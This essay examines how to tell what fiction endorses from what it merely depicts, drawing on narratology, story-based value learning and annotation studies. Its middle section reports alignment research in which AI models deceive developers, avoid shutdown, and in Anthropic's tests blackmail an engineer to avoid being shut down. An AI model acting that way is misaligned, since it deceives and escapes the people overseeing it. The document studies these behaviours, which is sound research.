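# How to tell what a story endorses from what it only depicts

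## What it means for a story to depict or to endorse an act

Stories teach people about right and wrong, and they show plenty of wrongdoing as they do it. A story about honesty, for example, usually needs a liar. Readers can mostly tell which conduct is admirable without effort, but they would struggle to explain how, and they do not always agree. Critics have argued about this since at least the eighteenth century. Computer scientists took it up in the 2010s, when some proposed teaching machines human values by having them read stories. The question has become more pressing now that novels are in the training data of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

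A *depicted act* is something a character does in the story, whatever anyone thinks of it. *Endorsement* is approval of that act by the author, the work or a community of readers. Depiction is usually easy to establish. Anyone who can follow the plot of *Macbeth* knows that Macbeth kills the king. Readers have to infer endorsement, because writers seldom state their approval outright.

### A fable with two thieves

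Even a very short story can show how hard it is to tell what a story endorses from what it only depicts. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) uses 709 fables and short stories to test whether language models can work out a moral, and its appendix reproduces "The Wolf and the Lion". A wolf has stolen a lamb from a fold and is carrying it to his lair when a lion meets him and seizes it. From a safe distance, the wolf exclaims, "You have unrighteously taken that which was mine from me!" The lion jeers, "It was righteously yours, eh? The gift of a friend?" The fable ends there. It contains four acts that someone might approve of or condemn.

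| Act | Who does it | Judgment of it in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Steals a lamb from the fold | Wolf | The narrator's word "stolen"; the lion's sarcasm |
| Takes the lamb from the wolf | Lion | The wolf's word "unrighteously" |
| Accuses the lion and claims the lamb as his own | Wolf | The lion's sarcasm |
| Jeers at the wolf | Lion | None, beyond the narrator's "jeeringly" |

The only character who condemns the lion's robbery is the wolf, who stole the lamb first and wants it back. The lion alone mocks that theft, and he has just taken the lamb for himself. Their opinions are part of what happens in the story, so they count as depicted, just as the thefts do. A program that took the wolf's word "unrighteously" as the fable's verdict would mistake a character's opinion for the story's.

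Most readers will still be fairly sure that the wolf's theft was wrong and his complaint hollow. The lion is harder to judge. Marcuzzo and colleagues showed their annotators several candidate morals for this fable. One is that others can take by evil means what you got by evil means, which makes the lion's seizure evil too. Another is that a wrongdoer cannot complain about being wronged, which also treats the seizure as a wrong but denies the wolf any standing to object. Neither moral settles whether the lion was right to jeer, although the fable makes its point through his jeer. Readers therefore have to judge acts rather than characters, since they can blame the lion for the robbery and still enjoy his answer.

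### Who does the endorsing

The person who wrote or told a story is its real author. That person's opinions are biographical facts, and letters and interviews are evidence for them. The story is evidence too, though weaker than it looks, because people sometimes write against their own convictions for money or to please a patron.

A reader who finishes a novel has formed a picture of the sort of person who would have written it, including what that person admires and will not forgive. In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the American critic Wayne Booth called this the *implied author*, a "second self" that the writer creates along with the work and that is "always distinct from the 'real man'" (quoted in Ogden, *On the Concept of "Implied Author"*). For questions of endorsement, the implied author is a set of values that a reader infers from the whole work. According to the entry on the term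 in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal, the audience searches the text for clues to these values and uses them to tell favored character traits from disfavored ones. A text cannot approve of anything, so when people talk about what "the work" endorses, they can sensibly mean what its implied author endorses.

The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Implied Author* (2013) explains that the signs of an implied author are in the text, but each reader perceives and weighs them differently. Two careful readers can therefore infer different implied authors from the same book. Anyone who claims to have a method for recovering a work's values should check it against more than one reader.

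The *narrator* is the voice that tells the story, and it may or may not share the work's values. Booth developed the idea of the implied author in connection with untrustworthy narrators. Such a narrator's account departs from what Booth called the "norms of the work" (Alvarez Amoros, 2021). For example, a murderer can narrate his crimes with charm and full approval in a book that leaves readers appalled by him. Booth also saw how easily readers miss this difference. He warned that long stretches inside a character's head are "capable of blinding us" to judgments that the narrator does not share (quoted in Literariness' *Key Theories of Wayne C. Booth*, 2017).

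When the evaluations in a work contradict each other, the ideal reader sides with whichever entity stands highest in the work's hierarchy, according to The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Implied Reader*. Narrators ordinarily stand above characters, and the implied author above the narrator. In the fable, the ideal reader therefore accepts the narrator's "stolen" over the wolf's "mine". The rule doesn't settle how to judge the lion, because the narrator uses only neutral verbs for what he does.

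The remaining party is a community of readers, real people in some place and period whose verdicts can be counted. David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) describes a case in which the parties disagree. In Racine's tragedy *Athalie*, the high priest Joad finds Josabet talking with a priest of Baal, and asks whether she is not afraid that the earth will open and pour out flames to devour them both. Hume reports that audiences in Paris received such speeches with great applause. In London, he thought, spectators would be just as pleased to hear Jupiter threaten Juno with a beating. He had no doubt that the play itself dresses up religious hatred with every possible pomp and makes it the heroes' leading trait. So the implied author and the Paris audiences approve of Joad's outburst, and the London audiences do not. Racine's private opinion could differ from the implied author's.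 Even if he had thought Joad a fanatic and written the part only to please a patron, every line could be the same, and the implied author would still approve of the outburst.

Hume had no patience with readers who object to harmless differences of custom, such as Homeric princesses who fetch water from the spring. His example was part of a larger complaint that vicious conduct disfigures a poem when it is described "without being marked with the proper characters of blame and disapprobation", a fault he found in Homer and the Greek tragedians. He could excuse the poet for this, because of the manners of his age, and still be unable to relish the composition. This is close to the distinction Booth drew two centuries later between the real author and the implied one.

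The absence of blame does not establish that a work endorses a vice, so we cannot simply count every unblamed vice against the work, as the complaint suggests. Writers leave out marks of blame when they expect readers to supply them. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained programs to recognize socially acceptable behavior and found this omission a practical obstacle. Stories very rarely spell out their norms, because authors assume that readers already know them. The narrator's silence about the lion could mean approval, or it could mean that the teller thought the point too obvious to make.

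Even an explicit moral may come from someone other than the teller. Aesop gave no moral for "The Wolf and the Raven", another fable in Marcuzzo and colleagues' collection; Roger L'Estrange added one in his 1692 translation. During annotation, the researchers also replaced morals that reflected outdated values with newer ones that still fitted the plot. Depending on the fable, the "correct" moral can therefore reflect the values of an ancient storyteller, a seventeenth-century translator or a research group in 2025.

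### The assumption that protagonists behave well

Early work on teaching machines from stories passed over most of this. Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, hypothesized that an artificial intelligence able to understand stories could learn the tacit values of the culture that produced them. They argued that nobody can list everything a machine should not do, but every culture has already written down thousands of examples of people getting along. They knew that the examples were mixed, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* quotes their remark that stories contain "examples of proper and improper behavior". To tell the two apart, they relied on the protagonist. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, wrote that one can view entertaining fiction as examples of protagonists "enacting the values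 of the culture to which they belong", and the actions of characters as demonstrations of appropriate behavior.

Their system, Quixote, took a set of simple stories about one task, grouped sentences that described the same event, and worked out the orders in which the events could happen. This produced a branching tree of acceptable plots. A learning agent in a simulated world then earned a reward for each action that moved it along the tree. The standard example was a robot that has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. It would learn to rob the pharmacy without the story-based rewards, but rewards from stories about ordinary customers teach it to wait in line and pay. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), described the agent as earning rewards for acting like the protagonist instead of randomly or like the antagonist.

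However, the mechanism does not detect a protagonist or anyone's approval. In a companion paper, *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) gave Quixote 60 stories from crowd workers about how a bank robbery would take place, with two characters, John the robber and Sally the teller. In a typical story, John shows his gun, demands the money and leaves with it, and the police later arrest him. An action that advanced one of these plots earned a base reward of 2, scaled by how closely its description matched the story. Every other action incurred a penalty of 1. The agents learned to act out a robbery. In one run, the software failed to match the police's actions to the sentences about them, and the agents learned a robbery in which the police play no part.

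For Harrison and Riedl this was a success, since they wanted believable characters for games. The pharmacy agent is honest because people had written honest stories for it, so the approval of honesty came from the choice of stories, before the program had processed any of them. In remarks that a LessWrong post on the research reproduces, Riedl explained that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating the stories it had received.

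Stories that nobody commissioned for this purpose are harder to use. Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil* pointed out that Robin Hood is a criminal and the hero, and that literature is full of anti-heroes. Riedl replied that he was uncomfortable with anyone curating the stories, and that with enough of them a program would find the average behavior. This is hard to reconcile with an observation in his own 2016 paper that stories interesting enough to tell are all outliers in some sense, and that people often tell them because something departed from the norm. Averaging over a library of crime fiction would therefore show what crime writers find worth telling.

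"The Wolf and the Lion" is a counterexample to the assumption, which would imply that the culture approves of stealing lambs if the wolf is the protagonist, or of robbing thieves if the lion is. By 2019, Frazier and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, had softened the claim to say that protagonists "often" exemplify the virtues a society idealizes and that antagonists regularly violate its norms. That is probably true, but a program still has to determine whether each story is an exception.

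### What language models take from depicted acts

Language models learn from far more fiction than the few dozen stories Quixote had. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) traces the practice to the first GPT, from 2018, and Google's BERT, which were both trained on BookCorpus, a collection of seven thousand novels. Novels have been a regular part of training data since. The paper cites a count in which about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. During this training, a model learns to predict the words of the wolf's theft, his protest and the lion's answer in the same way, and no label marks which acts the story approves of. The model might learn this anyway, since many of the cues are in the text. Two studies from 2026 come close to testing whether it does.

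Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text, one on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents the AI takes the aligned option, which respects human intentions and oversight, and in the other's it takes the misaligned one, for instance by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, science fiction and film synopses. The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it picked the misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the "Article" questions.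 The team wrote none for the "Textbook" questions, to test whether any effect would carry over.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, Article questions | Misaligned choices, Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

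Reading about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to the new questions, while reading about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not. Guessing between the two options would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may mean only that the model lost a weak preference for the aligned answer. After all four models were trained as chat assistants in the same way and prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents still chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

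So depicted conduct can shape what a model does, at least when the character is an AI and the model is playing one. The experiment was not about endorsement and cannot isolate its effect. Its four conditions vary what the AI in the documents chooses, but none holds that choice fixed while varying whether the document admires or deplores it. Each document also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, so the act always appeared with a case for it.

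The filter targeted discussion of AI in general and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Hardly anyone thinks the film endorses HAL's actions. The filtered model's misaligned choices dropped from 45% to 31%, as we would expect if models copy villains even when the story disapproves of them. This is only a hint, because the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, including sober technical discussion, and nobody can say how much of the drop came from removing villains.

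Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, came to suspect that the villains had influenced its models while investigating why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. They think that where the training has a gap, the model treats the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and falls back on its expectations of how an AI in a story behaves, which it "most likely" learned from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The role of science fiction remains a conjecture, since they report no experiment that removes science fiction from the training data.

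The team did add other fiction, generating stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to a set of documents about the constitution cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of both stories and documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories narrate the character's reasons and state of mind along with its actions. The team believes this matters but does not know what the stories need in order to work, and says any stories about a kind and ethical AI might do.

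A separate experiment in the same work bears more directly on whether models learn anything beyond the act itself. Training on transcripts of an assistant declining a temptation lowered the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to reason openly about its values lowered it to about 3%. The assistant acted the same way in both sets, so the words around the act accounted for most of the difference. Those words were the assistant's own reasons, as if the wolf in the fable explained why he leaves the lamb alone. The transcripts had no narrator to judge the assistant, and such a judgment would be a different kind of evidence.

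The helpful material in both studies depicts good conduct and also endorses it, so neither study tests the effect of endorsement alone. To test that, someone would have to write two versions of the same plot, say one in which an AI deceives its overseers, so that one version leads readers to approve of the deception and the other leads them to condemn it, and then train a model on each. If the two models behaved alike, cautionary tales about machines would be as risky to train on as stories that celebrate the same behavior. If they behaved differently, anyone choosing training text would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of story apart.

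## Deciding what to label and collecting human moral judgments

Anyone who builds a method for detecting endorsement needs human judgments to test it, and usually to train it. If researchers ask annotators only which acts in a story are wrong, an answer of "wrong" can mean that the story condemns the act, that the annotator condemns it, or merely that the annotator found it odd. Researchers can't separate these meanings afterwards, so they have several choices to make before they recruit anyone.

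### Choosing what to ask

Researchers first need to decide what to label. A single label for "The Wolf and the Lion" would have to cover two thefts, a complaint and a jeer. One label per character has a similar problem, because the lion's robbery and his jeer may deserve different verdicts. Labeling each act avoids this, but someone has to find all the acts. Most researchers use larger units. Reinig, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis*, reviewed 116 papers and found that 77 analyzed whole documents. These were mostly tweets and Reddit posts, and one label may be enough for a tweet, though not for a novel. Only nine papers recorded who holds each moral view and what the view is about.

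Annotators also need to know whose approval they are reporting. Reinig and colleagues cite a Reddit comment that called the Dutch politician Geert Wilders "worryingly on the fascist side of things". Three trained coders labeled the moral values in the comment. One chose authority, probably thinking of Wilders's values, while the other two included equality, which is closer to the writer's. All three may have understood the comment the same way but labeled different people's values. To prevent this, Reinig and colleagues recommend recording the holder and the target of every judgment. For the fable, annotators would then record the wolf's condemnation of the lion's robbery separately from the fable's condemnation of the wolf's theft.

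Coders can also judge the work's own view. Clifford and Jerit did this with news articles, according to the review of earlier projects in *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018). Their coder marked whether each article as a whole endorsed or rejected the moral words in it, and a second coder did the same for a random subset. Agreement for the coding overall was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

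The obvious people to ask about a community are its members, but that can be expensive. Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Social Story Frames*, studied reactions to stories in more than 50 Reddit forums and could not afford to survey them all. They instead asked US adults how likely certain reactions, written by a language model, would be among "many readers from this community". The recruits rated the reactions plausible at least 94% of the time, but they were outsiders, and the forums' members might react differently. Other studies would do well to copy how the scheme separates readers' opinion of a character from the moral they draw and from their stance toward the view in the post, since a reader can like the narrator but reject her point.

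Annotators also need different instructions depending on whether the goal is to learn what people believe or to teach a program one set of beliefs. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which invites annotators to give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which has them apply a single view from written guidelines. Questions about what a story endorses don't fit neatly into either paradigm, because annotators report someone else's approval but have to infer it themselves. Guidelines can specify whose approval counts and what evidence to use, but should let annotators decide whether the story shows approval.

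The answer options need as much care as the question. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from the titles of Reddit posts and advice columns and from short everyday stories. They ignored the votes that one of the forums uses to judge its posters. Crowd workers responded to the situations with 292,000 "rules of thumb", each judging an action. They wrote four for "Punching a friend who stole from me": it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal from others, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge.

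Workers then labeled the rules and the actions in them on 12 attributes. They recorded the judgment in each rule on a five-point scale from very bad to very good, even if they disagreed with it, and separately estimated how many people would agree. Other questions covered legality, cultural pressure, and whether the character does the thing or only might. A single right-or-wrong question would have mixed all this together. However, the middle of the five-point scale is labeled "Expected / OK", so it doesn't distinguish acts that people merely tolerate from acts they expect of everybody.

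Because the workers saw only one sentence, their labels describe a community's norms and cannot show what any story endorses. The community was also narrow. Of the 137 workers, 89% were white, and nearly all had spent ten or more years in the United States.

A question about what a story endorses needs a "left open" option alongside "approves" and "condemns". Without it, annotators who think the fable gives no verdict on the lion's jeer have to guess, and their guesses will look like disagreement about the fable even though they all agree that it leaves the matter open. A "neutral" option doesn't solve this, because annotators might also choose it when approval is mixed or when they haven't seen enough of the story to say. Each of those answers should have its own option.

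Annotators' answers can also depend on how much of the story they see. The sentence "the lion seized the lamb" reads differently once we know that the wolf had stolen the lamb. In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) used a program rather than annotators to measure how much each part of a story reveals. Each of their 12,000 stories has seven sentences. A crowd worker picked a norm from Social Chemistry 101 and wrote a situation, a person's intention, one action that achieves the intention while following the norm, one that achieves it by breaking the norm, and a consequence for each action.

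Emelin and colleagues trained a language model to tell moral actions from immoral ones and tested it on three sets of stories, each chosen to be hard in a different way. In one of their stories, about keeping pets on a leash, James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on the leash for an hour, and she flops down exhausted, or lets her run free, and she jumps on a pedestrian who threatens to call animal control.

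| What the model sees | Accuracy on the three test sets |
|---|---|
| The action alone | 79–84% |
| The action and the norm | 87–92% |
| The action, norm, situation and intention | 90–93% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% |

The last step has little to do with moral understanding. Workers tended to give good actions pleasant consequences and bad actions unpleasant ones, so the model only had to detect how the story turned out. Annotators who see an ending can use the same shortcut. They should still see it if they are labeling what the work endorses, because the ending is part of the work. But if a researcher later uses their labels to test whether punishments reveal endorsement, the two may match partly because the annotators inferred endorsement from the punishments.

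Each worker on Moral Stories wrote one action to obey a norm and one to break it, so nobody had to infer the labels. Emelin and colleagues also left out controversial norms. The stories can therefore test whether a program applies a widely accepted norm correctly, but not whether it can work out what an author thinks of an act.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read 100 acts and mark each one as endorsed or not endorsed by its story.

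| | Ben: endorsed | Ben: not endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: endorsed** | 10 | 10 |
| **Ana: not endorsed** | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 acts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each of them answers "endorsed" only 20 times. If they answered at random at those rates, both would choose "endorsed" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the acts and "not endorsed" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes 68% agreement by luck. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

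κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything below chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar measures for larger groups of annotators.

To grade a program, researchers usually take one set of labels as correct. Say Ana is the program and Ben is right. She then has 10 true positives (TP), 70 true negatives (TN), 10 false positives (FP), where she wrongly answered "endorsed", and 10 false negatives (FN), where she missed an endorsed act. Her *precision*, the share of her positive answers that are correct, is 10 out of 20. So is her *recall*, the share of the real positives that she finds. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* combines all four counts:

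MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) = (700 − 100) / 1600 = 0.375

It equals kappa here because Ana and Ben use each answer equally often. When they don't, the two measures differ somewhat.

A program that always answers "not endorsed" also gets 80 of the 100 acts right. This 80% is the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and an accuracy figure means little without it. The program's kappa is 0. The formula for its Matthews correlation gives zero divided by zero, which is set to 0 by convention.

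### Goofus and Gallant

Frazier and colleagues found stories that didn't need annotators. *Goofus and Gallant* is a comic strip that has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always misbehaves, so the character's name shows whether the strip approves of the behavior. The assumption that protagonists behave well is false for many stories, but this strip is designed to make it true.

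The team used only strips from 1995 to 2017, because manners had changed since the early ones. They extracted 1,387 sentences, labeled Gallant's as normative and Goofus's as non-normative, and replaced both names with pronouns so that a program could not infer the label from the name. They used half the sentences for training and half for testing.

The best model was BERT, an early language model from Google, which classified 90.8% of the test sentences correctly after training on the strip. XLNet, a similar model, reached 84.6%. Without that training, both got about 61%. Twenty human participants scored 81.8%.

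This doesn't mean that BERT understood manners better than people do. It had studied nearly 700 other sentences from the same strip, while the participants had only their own sense of normal behavior. Their errors were also lopsided. About 93% of the acts they accepted were Gallant's, but they accepted only 77% of Gallant's acts, so they mostly went wrong by rejecting something the strip approves of. (Frazier and colleagues list a Matthews correlation of 0.277 for the participants, but their other figures imply about 0.65, so this is probably a misprint.)

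To see whether the models could judge more than one comic strip, the team tried them on two other collections. *Plotto* is a 1928 manual for fiction writers that lists hundreds of plot points. In one, a man heavily in debt forges a friend's name on a note; in another, a man tries to prove the innocence of a friend accused of a crime. The second collection came from fan-written plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. Crowd workers labeled this collection. The team tested each model twice, first with no training beyond the comic strip ("zero-shot") and again after further training on labeled sentences from the new collection.

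BERT's zero-shot accuracy on Plotto was 74.1%. Frazier and colleagues do not give the majority baseline, but we can calculate it from BERT's precision of 0.494 and recall of 0.535. Let *p* be the share of items in the positive class, which is presumably the normative one.

- BERT finds 0.535*p* of the items correctly and misses 0.465*p*.
- At a precision of 0.494, it makes 0.506 / 0.494 = 1.024 false positives for every true positive, or 0.548*p* in all.
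- Its errors therefore add up to 1.013*p*. Since its accuracy is 74.1%, they must equal 25.9% of the items, so *p* is about 26%.

The other 74% are negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would do as well as BERT. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 278 items, half of the collection, on which BERT got 206 right and always answering "negative" would have got 207.

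BERT had still learned something. It found 38 of the 71 positive items, whereas a program that gave positive answers equally often but at random would find about 20. This shows up in the Matthews correlation of 0.34 but not in the accuracy. By the same calculation, 63% of the science fiction items are positive, so always answering "positive" would be 63% accurate.

| Collection | Model | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Matthews correlation |
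|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotto | BERT, zero-shot | 74.1% | 74% | 0.34 |
| Plotto | XLNet, zero-shot | 54.3% | 74% | 0.31 |
| Plotto | BERT, further training | 83.8% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Plotto | XLNet, further training | 83.8% | 74% | 0.55 |
| Science fiction | BERT, zero-shot | 65.0% | 63% | 0.38 |
| Science fiction | XLNet, zero-shot | 73.1% | 63% | 0.43 |
| Science fiction | BERT, further training | 87.4% | 63% | 0.75 |
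| Science fiction | XLNet, further training | 83.9% | 63% | 0.66 |

XLNet scores 20 points below both BERT and the baseline on Plotto, but its correlation is almost as high as BERT's. It identified nearly all the positive items but also labeled far too many others positive. Frazier and colleagues concluded that zero-shot transfer worked less well for science fiction than for Plotto, but both models' correlations were higher for science fiction.

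What the models learned from the comic strip carried over only a little to stories about forgers and starship captains. Further training on the new collection helped much more, though not for every model. An older kind of neural network reached 73.7% on Plotto after further training, but with a correlation of only 0.06, so it had learned little beyond giving the most common answer.

### What the crowd workers' labels record

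The strip's labels record what its makers approve of. For Plotto and science fiction, Frazier and colleagues instead asked the workers to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in its context. Surprise is a poor substitute for approval, because an admirable act such as giving a kidney to a stranger is surprising, and a pickpocket's theft is not. One of the team's examples of a normative event is that Kenobi and Skywalker traveled back to the planet Coruscant to report what had occurred, which is unobjectionable but not a moral example.

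For science fiction, workers also had to judge by the standards of the fictional universe. This rule sensibly keeps them from marking space travel as abnormal, but it could also lead them to accept a massacre by a villain who routinely commits massacres.

The 20 participants who judged *Goofus and Gallant* followed the same procedure, so their score of 81.8% suggests that the surprise question recovers approval fairly well for children's manners, where we know the right answer. Their tendency to reject Gallant's acts might come from the question, since a very considerate child is a little surprising. The question may do worse for adult fiction, which has many more admirable acts that are surprising and crimes that are predictable than a children's comic strip does.

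Five workers judged each item, and the team then discarded items without enough agreement. For Plotto, the team allowed one dissenter, which cut 900 plot points to 555. For science fiction it allowed none, which cut 800 events to 445. If the workers had flipped coins, 37.5% of the Plotto items and 6% of the science-fiction items would have survived, but 62% and 56% did. The workers therefore agreed well beyond chance, especially about science fiction. But the accuracy figures cover only acts that people found easy to judge, and the discarded items probably include many whose morality the story leaves open.

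The team's earlier removal of 562 of *Plotto*'s 1,462 plot points, before any labeling, matters even more for endorsement. The team explained that several were overtly racist or misogynistic. A test of endorsement needs such plot points because they are likely to show a writer in 1928 approving of something that readers today condemn, though it is reasonable to leave them out when teaching a program good behavior.

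### How far annotators agree

Weber and colleagues ran six studies with 1,028 coders to examine how reliably people label moral content. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a possible sixth. In the first four studies, students read political news and named the foundation that stood out most in each article, then did the same for the people and organizations in it. Some students had an hour of online training, and others took a year-long honors seminar with weekly practice.

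The average kappa for pairs of coders ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, depending on the group and the task. Training barely helped. For whole articles, the average was 0.20 in the most thoroughly trained group and 0.13 in the least trained. One pair from the most thoroughly trained group named the same moral foundation for only 53 of 126 articles.

Earlier projects had mostly reported agreement between coders above 0.7. Weber and colleagues suspect that coders in those projects talked to each other and gradually learned what the researchers expected, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate. Weber's coders worked separately through a website.

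They also argue that disagreement is not just noise, since coders with similar political views agreed more often. But all their predictors together, including the difficulty of the text and the coders' confidence, explained only 5.6% of the variation in agreement. The rest may be noise or differences that nobody measured.

Weber and colleagues simplified the task for their last two studies. Each coder highlighted passages related to one assigned foundation. If people recognize the foundations in the same way, passages highlighted for care should resemble other care passages more than they resemble passages for fairness or loyalty. Among the students in the fifth study, 23% to 35% of highlights met this test, depending on the foundation and the training. With five foundations, chance would give about 20%. A sixth study with 557 members of the public found the same general pattern. The highlights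 did clearly better than random ones generated by computer, but Weber and colleagues are generous in calling the agreement acceptable.

They expected fiction to be easier than news, because stories tend to make moral conflict explicit while reporters avoid taking sides. None of the six studies tested this. The annotators who matched fables to morals for Marcuzzo and colleagues did reach a kappa of 0.6 to 0.75 in a screening round, but they only had to choose from a short list.

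Low agreement is common elsewhere too. About half of the annotation projects that Reinig and colleagues list reported agreement below 0.5. The successful ones had usually filtered their texts for moral language beforehand, which suggests that people struggle most with whether a passage is about morality. In Shahid and colleagues' project on news, agreement on that question was −0.03, slightly worse than chance. When coders did agree that a sentence was moral, their agreement on its moral foundation was 0.85. Anyone labeling stories would therefore do well to settle the list of acts before asking for verdicts on them.

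Reinig and colleagues partly blame the instructions, since about half of the guidelines they could find were a page or shorter. Experience may also help, despite what Weber and colleagues found. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators decided whether 150 texts were moralizing, and the three experts, who had each worked on the project for more than a year, agreed with one another most. But this may be partly because they had learned each other's habits while working together.

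### What to do with disagreement

Researchers can discard disputed items, as Frazier and colleagues did, take the majority view, or keep all the answers. Fifty people judged each of 400 rules from Social Chemistry 101, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses these judgments. With 50 answers, a researcher can tell a rule that divides people evenly from one with a few dissenters, which is hard to do with five.

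Another approach is to look for groups of annotators who judge alike. In *ARGUS* (2026), annotators decided whether online comments were stories, and their overall agreement was 0.40. When the researchers grouped them by how often they agreed with each other, agreement rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. The researchers took this as a sign that the groups see stories differently. But sorting people by agreement will raise agreement within the groups even if the differences are random, so the groups would need to differ in some other way as well to support that conclusion.

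Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, treated the correct label as unknown and estimated it together with each annotator's error rates. For example, suppose that 30% of texts contain moral content, and that each annotator misses half of it and wrongly reports it in 10% of the other texts. One annotator marks a text as moral and two do not. The majority rule makes the text non-moral. A rule that counts any single mark makes it moral. The Bayesian method multiplies the probabilities of each annotator's answer under both possibilities:

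- If the text is moral: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375
- If it is not: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0567

The probability that it is moral is 0.0375 / (0.0375 + 0.0567), or about 40%. The two annotators who saw no moral content count for less than they would under majority rule, because such annotators often miss it.

Skorski and Landowska applied the method to more than 250,000 annotations of tweets, news passages and Reddit comments, and compared the annotators with the language models Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for the human annotators. But the models raised more false alarms, 16.1% compared with 10.1%.

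For instance, no human annotator marked a comment asking whether French president Emmanuel Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", but Claude marked it for care, fairness and authority. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts where the models had found much more than the annotators, and agreed with the models in most cases.

The size of the models' advantage depends heavily on how disagreements between annotators are resolved. Earlier in 2025, the same two researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*. They counted a moral value as present if any annotator had marked it, and by that rule Claude Sonnet 4 missed 31.6% of the Reddit comments about care, compared with 5.3% by the Bayesian estimates. The Bayesian calculation also included each language model as an annotator, so a model's answers had some influence on the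 labels used to grade it.

Language models also identified morality more often than people did in *The Moralization Corpus*, where they labeled 59% of the 150 test texts as moralizing, compared with 49% in the reference labels.

For someone studying stories, the models' sensitivity is useful mainly for finding passages to ask about. Skorski and Landowska asked the models whether moral values "are expressed in the text". In a tweet or a comment, the person expressing those values is usually the author, but in a story it is often a character, such as the wolf complaining to the lion. Even a correct mark therefore does not show whether the story endorses the value.

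## Finding out who is speaking and whether the narrator can be trusted

To use a moral judgment as evidence of what a story endorses, we first have to work out whose judgment it is. Suppose a novel includes the claim that the steward is a thief. If the cook says this to the butler, we learn what she thinks, or what she wants the butler to think. If the cook thinks it as she counts the spoons, we learn what she believes, but she may have miscounted. If the narrator says it, we are closer to what the novel endorses, provided the narrator shares the novel's values.

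One way to find the narrator's judgments is to take out what the characters say, then what they think, then any words the narrator repeats without adopting them. What remains is the narrator's own evaluation, and we then have to decide how far to trust it. Programs can do part of this work, but they are much better at identifying speech than thought.

### Finding quotations and their speakers

Most speech in English-language fiction is in quotation marks, so researchers have often treated finding it as routine data cleaning. *NightmareDiscourseBench* (Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh, 2026) shows how this goes wrong with Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), which reports speech with tags such as "said he" and no quotation marks. A program that looks for the marks will miss all of the dialogue.

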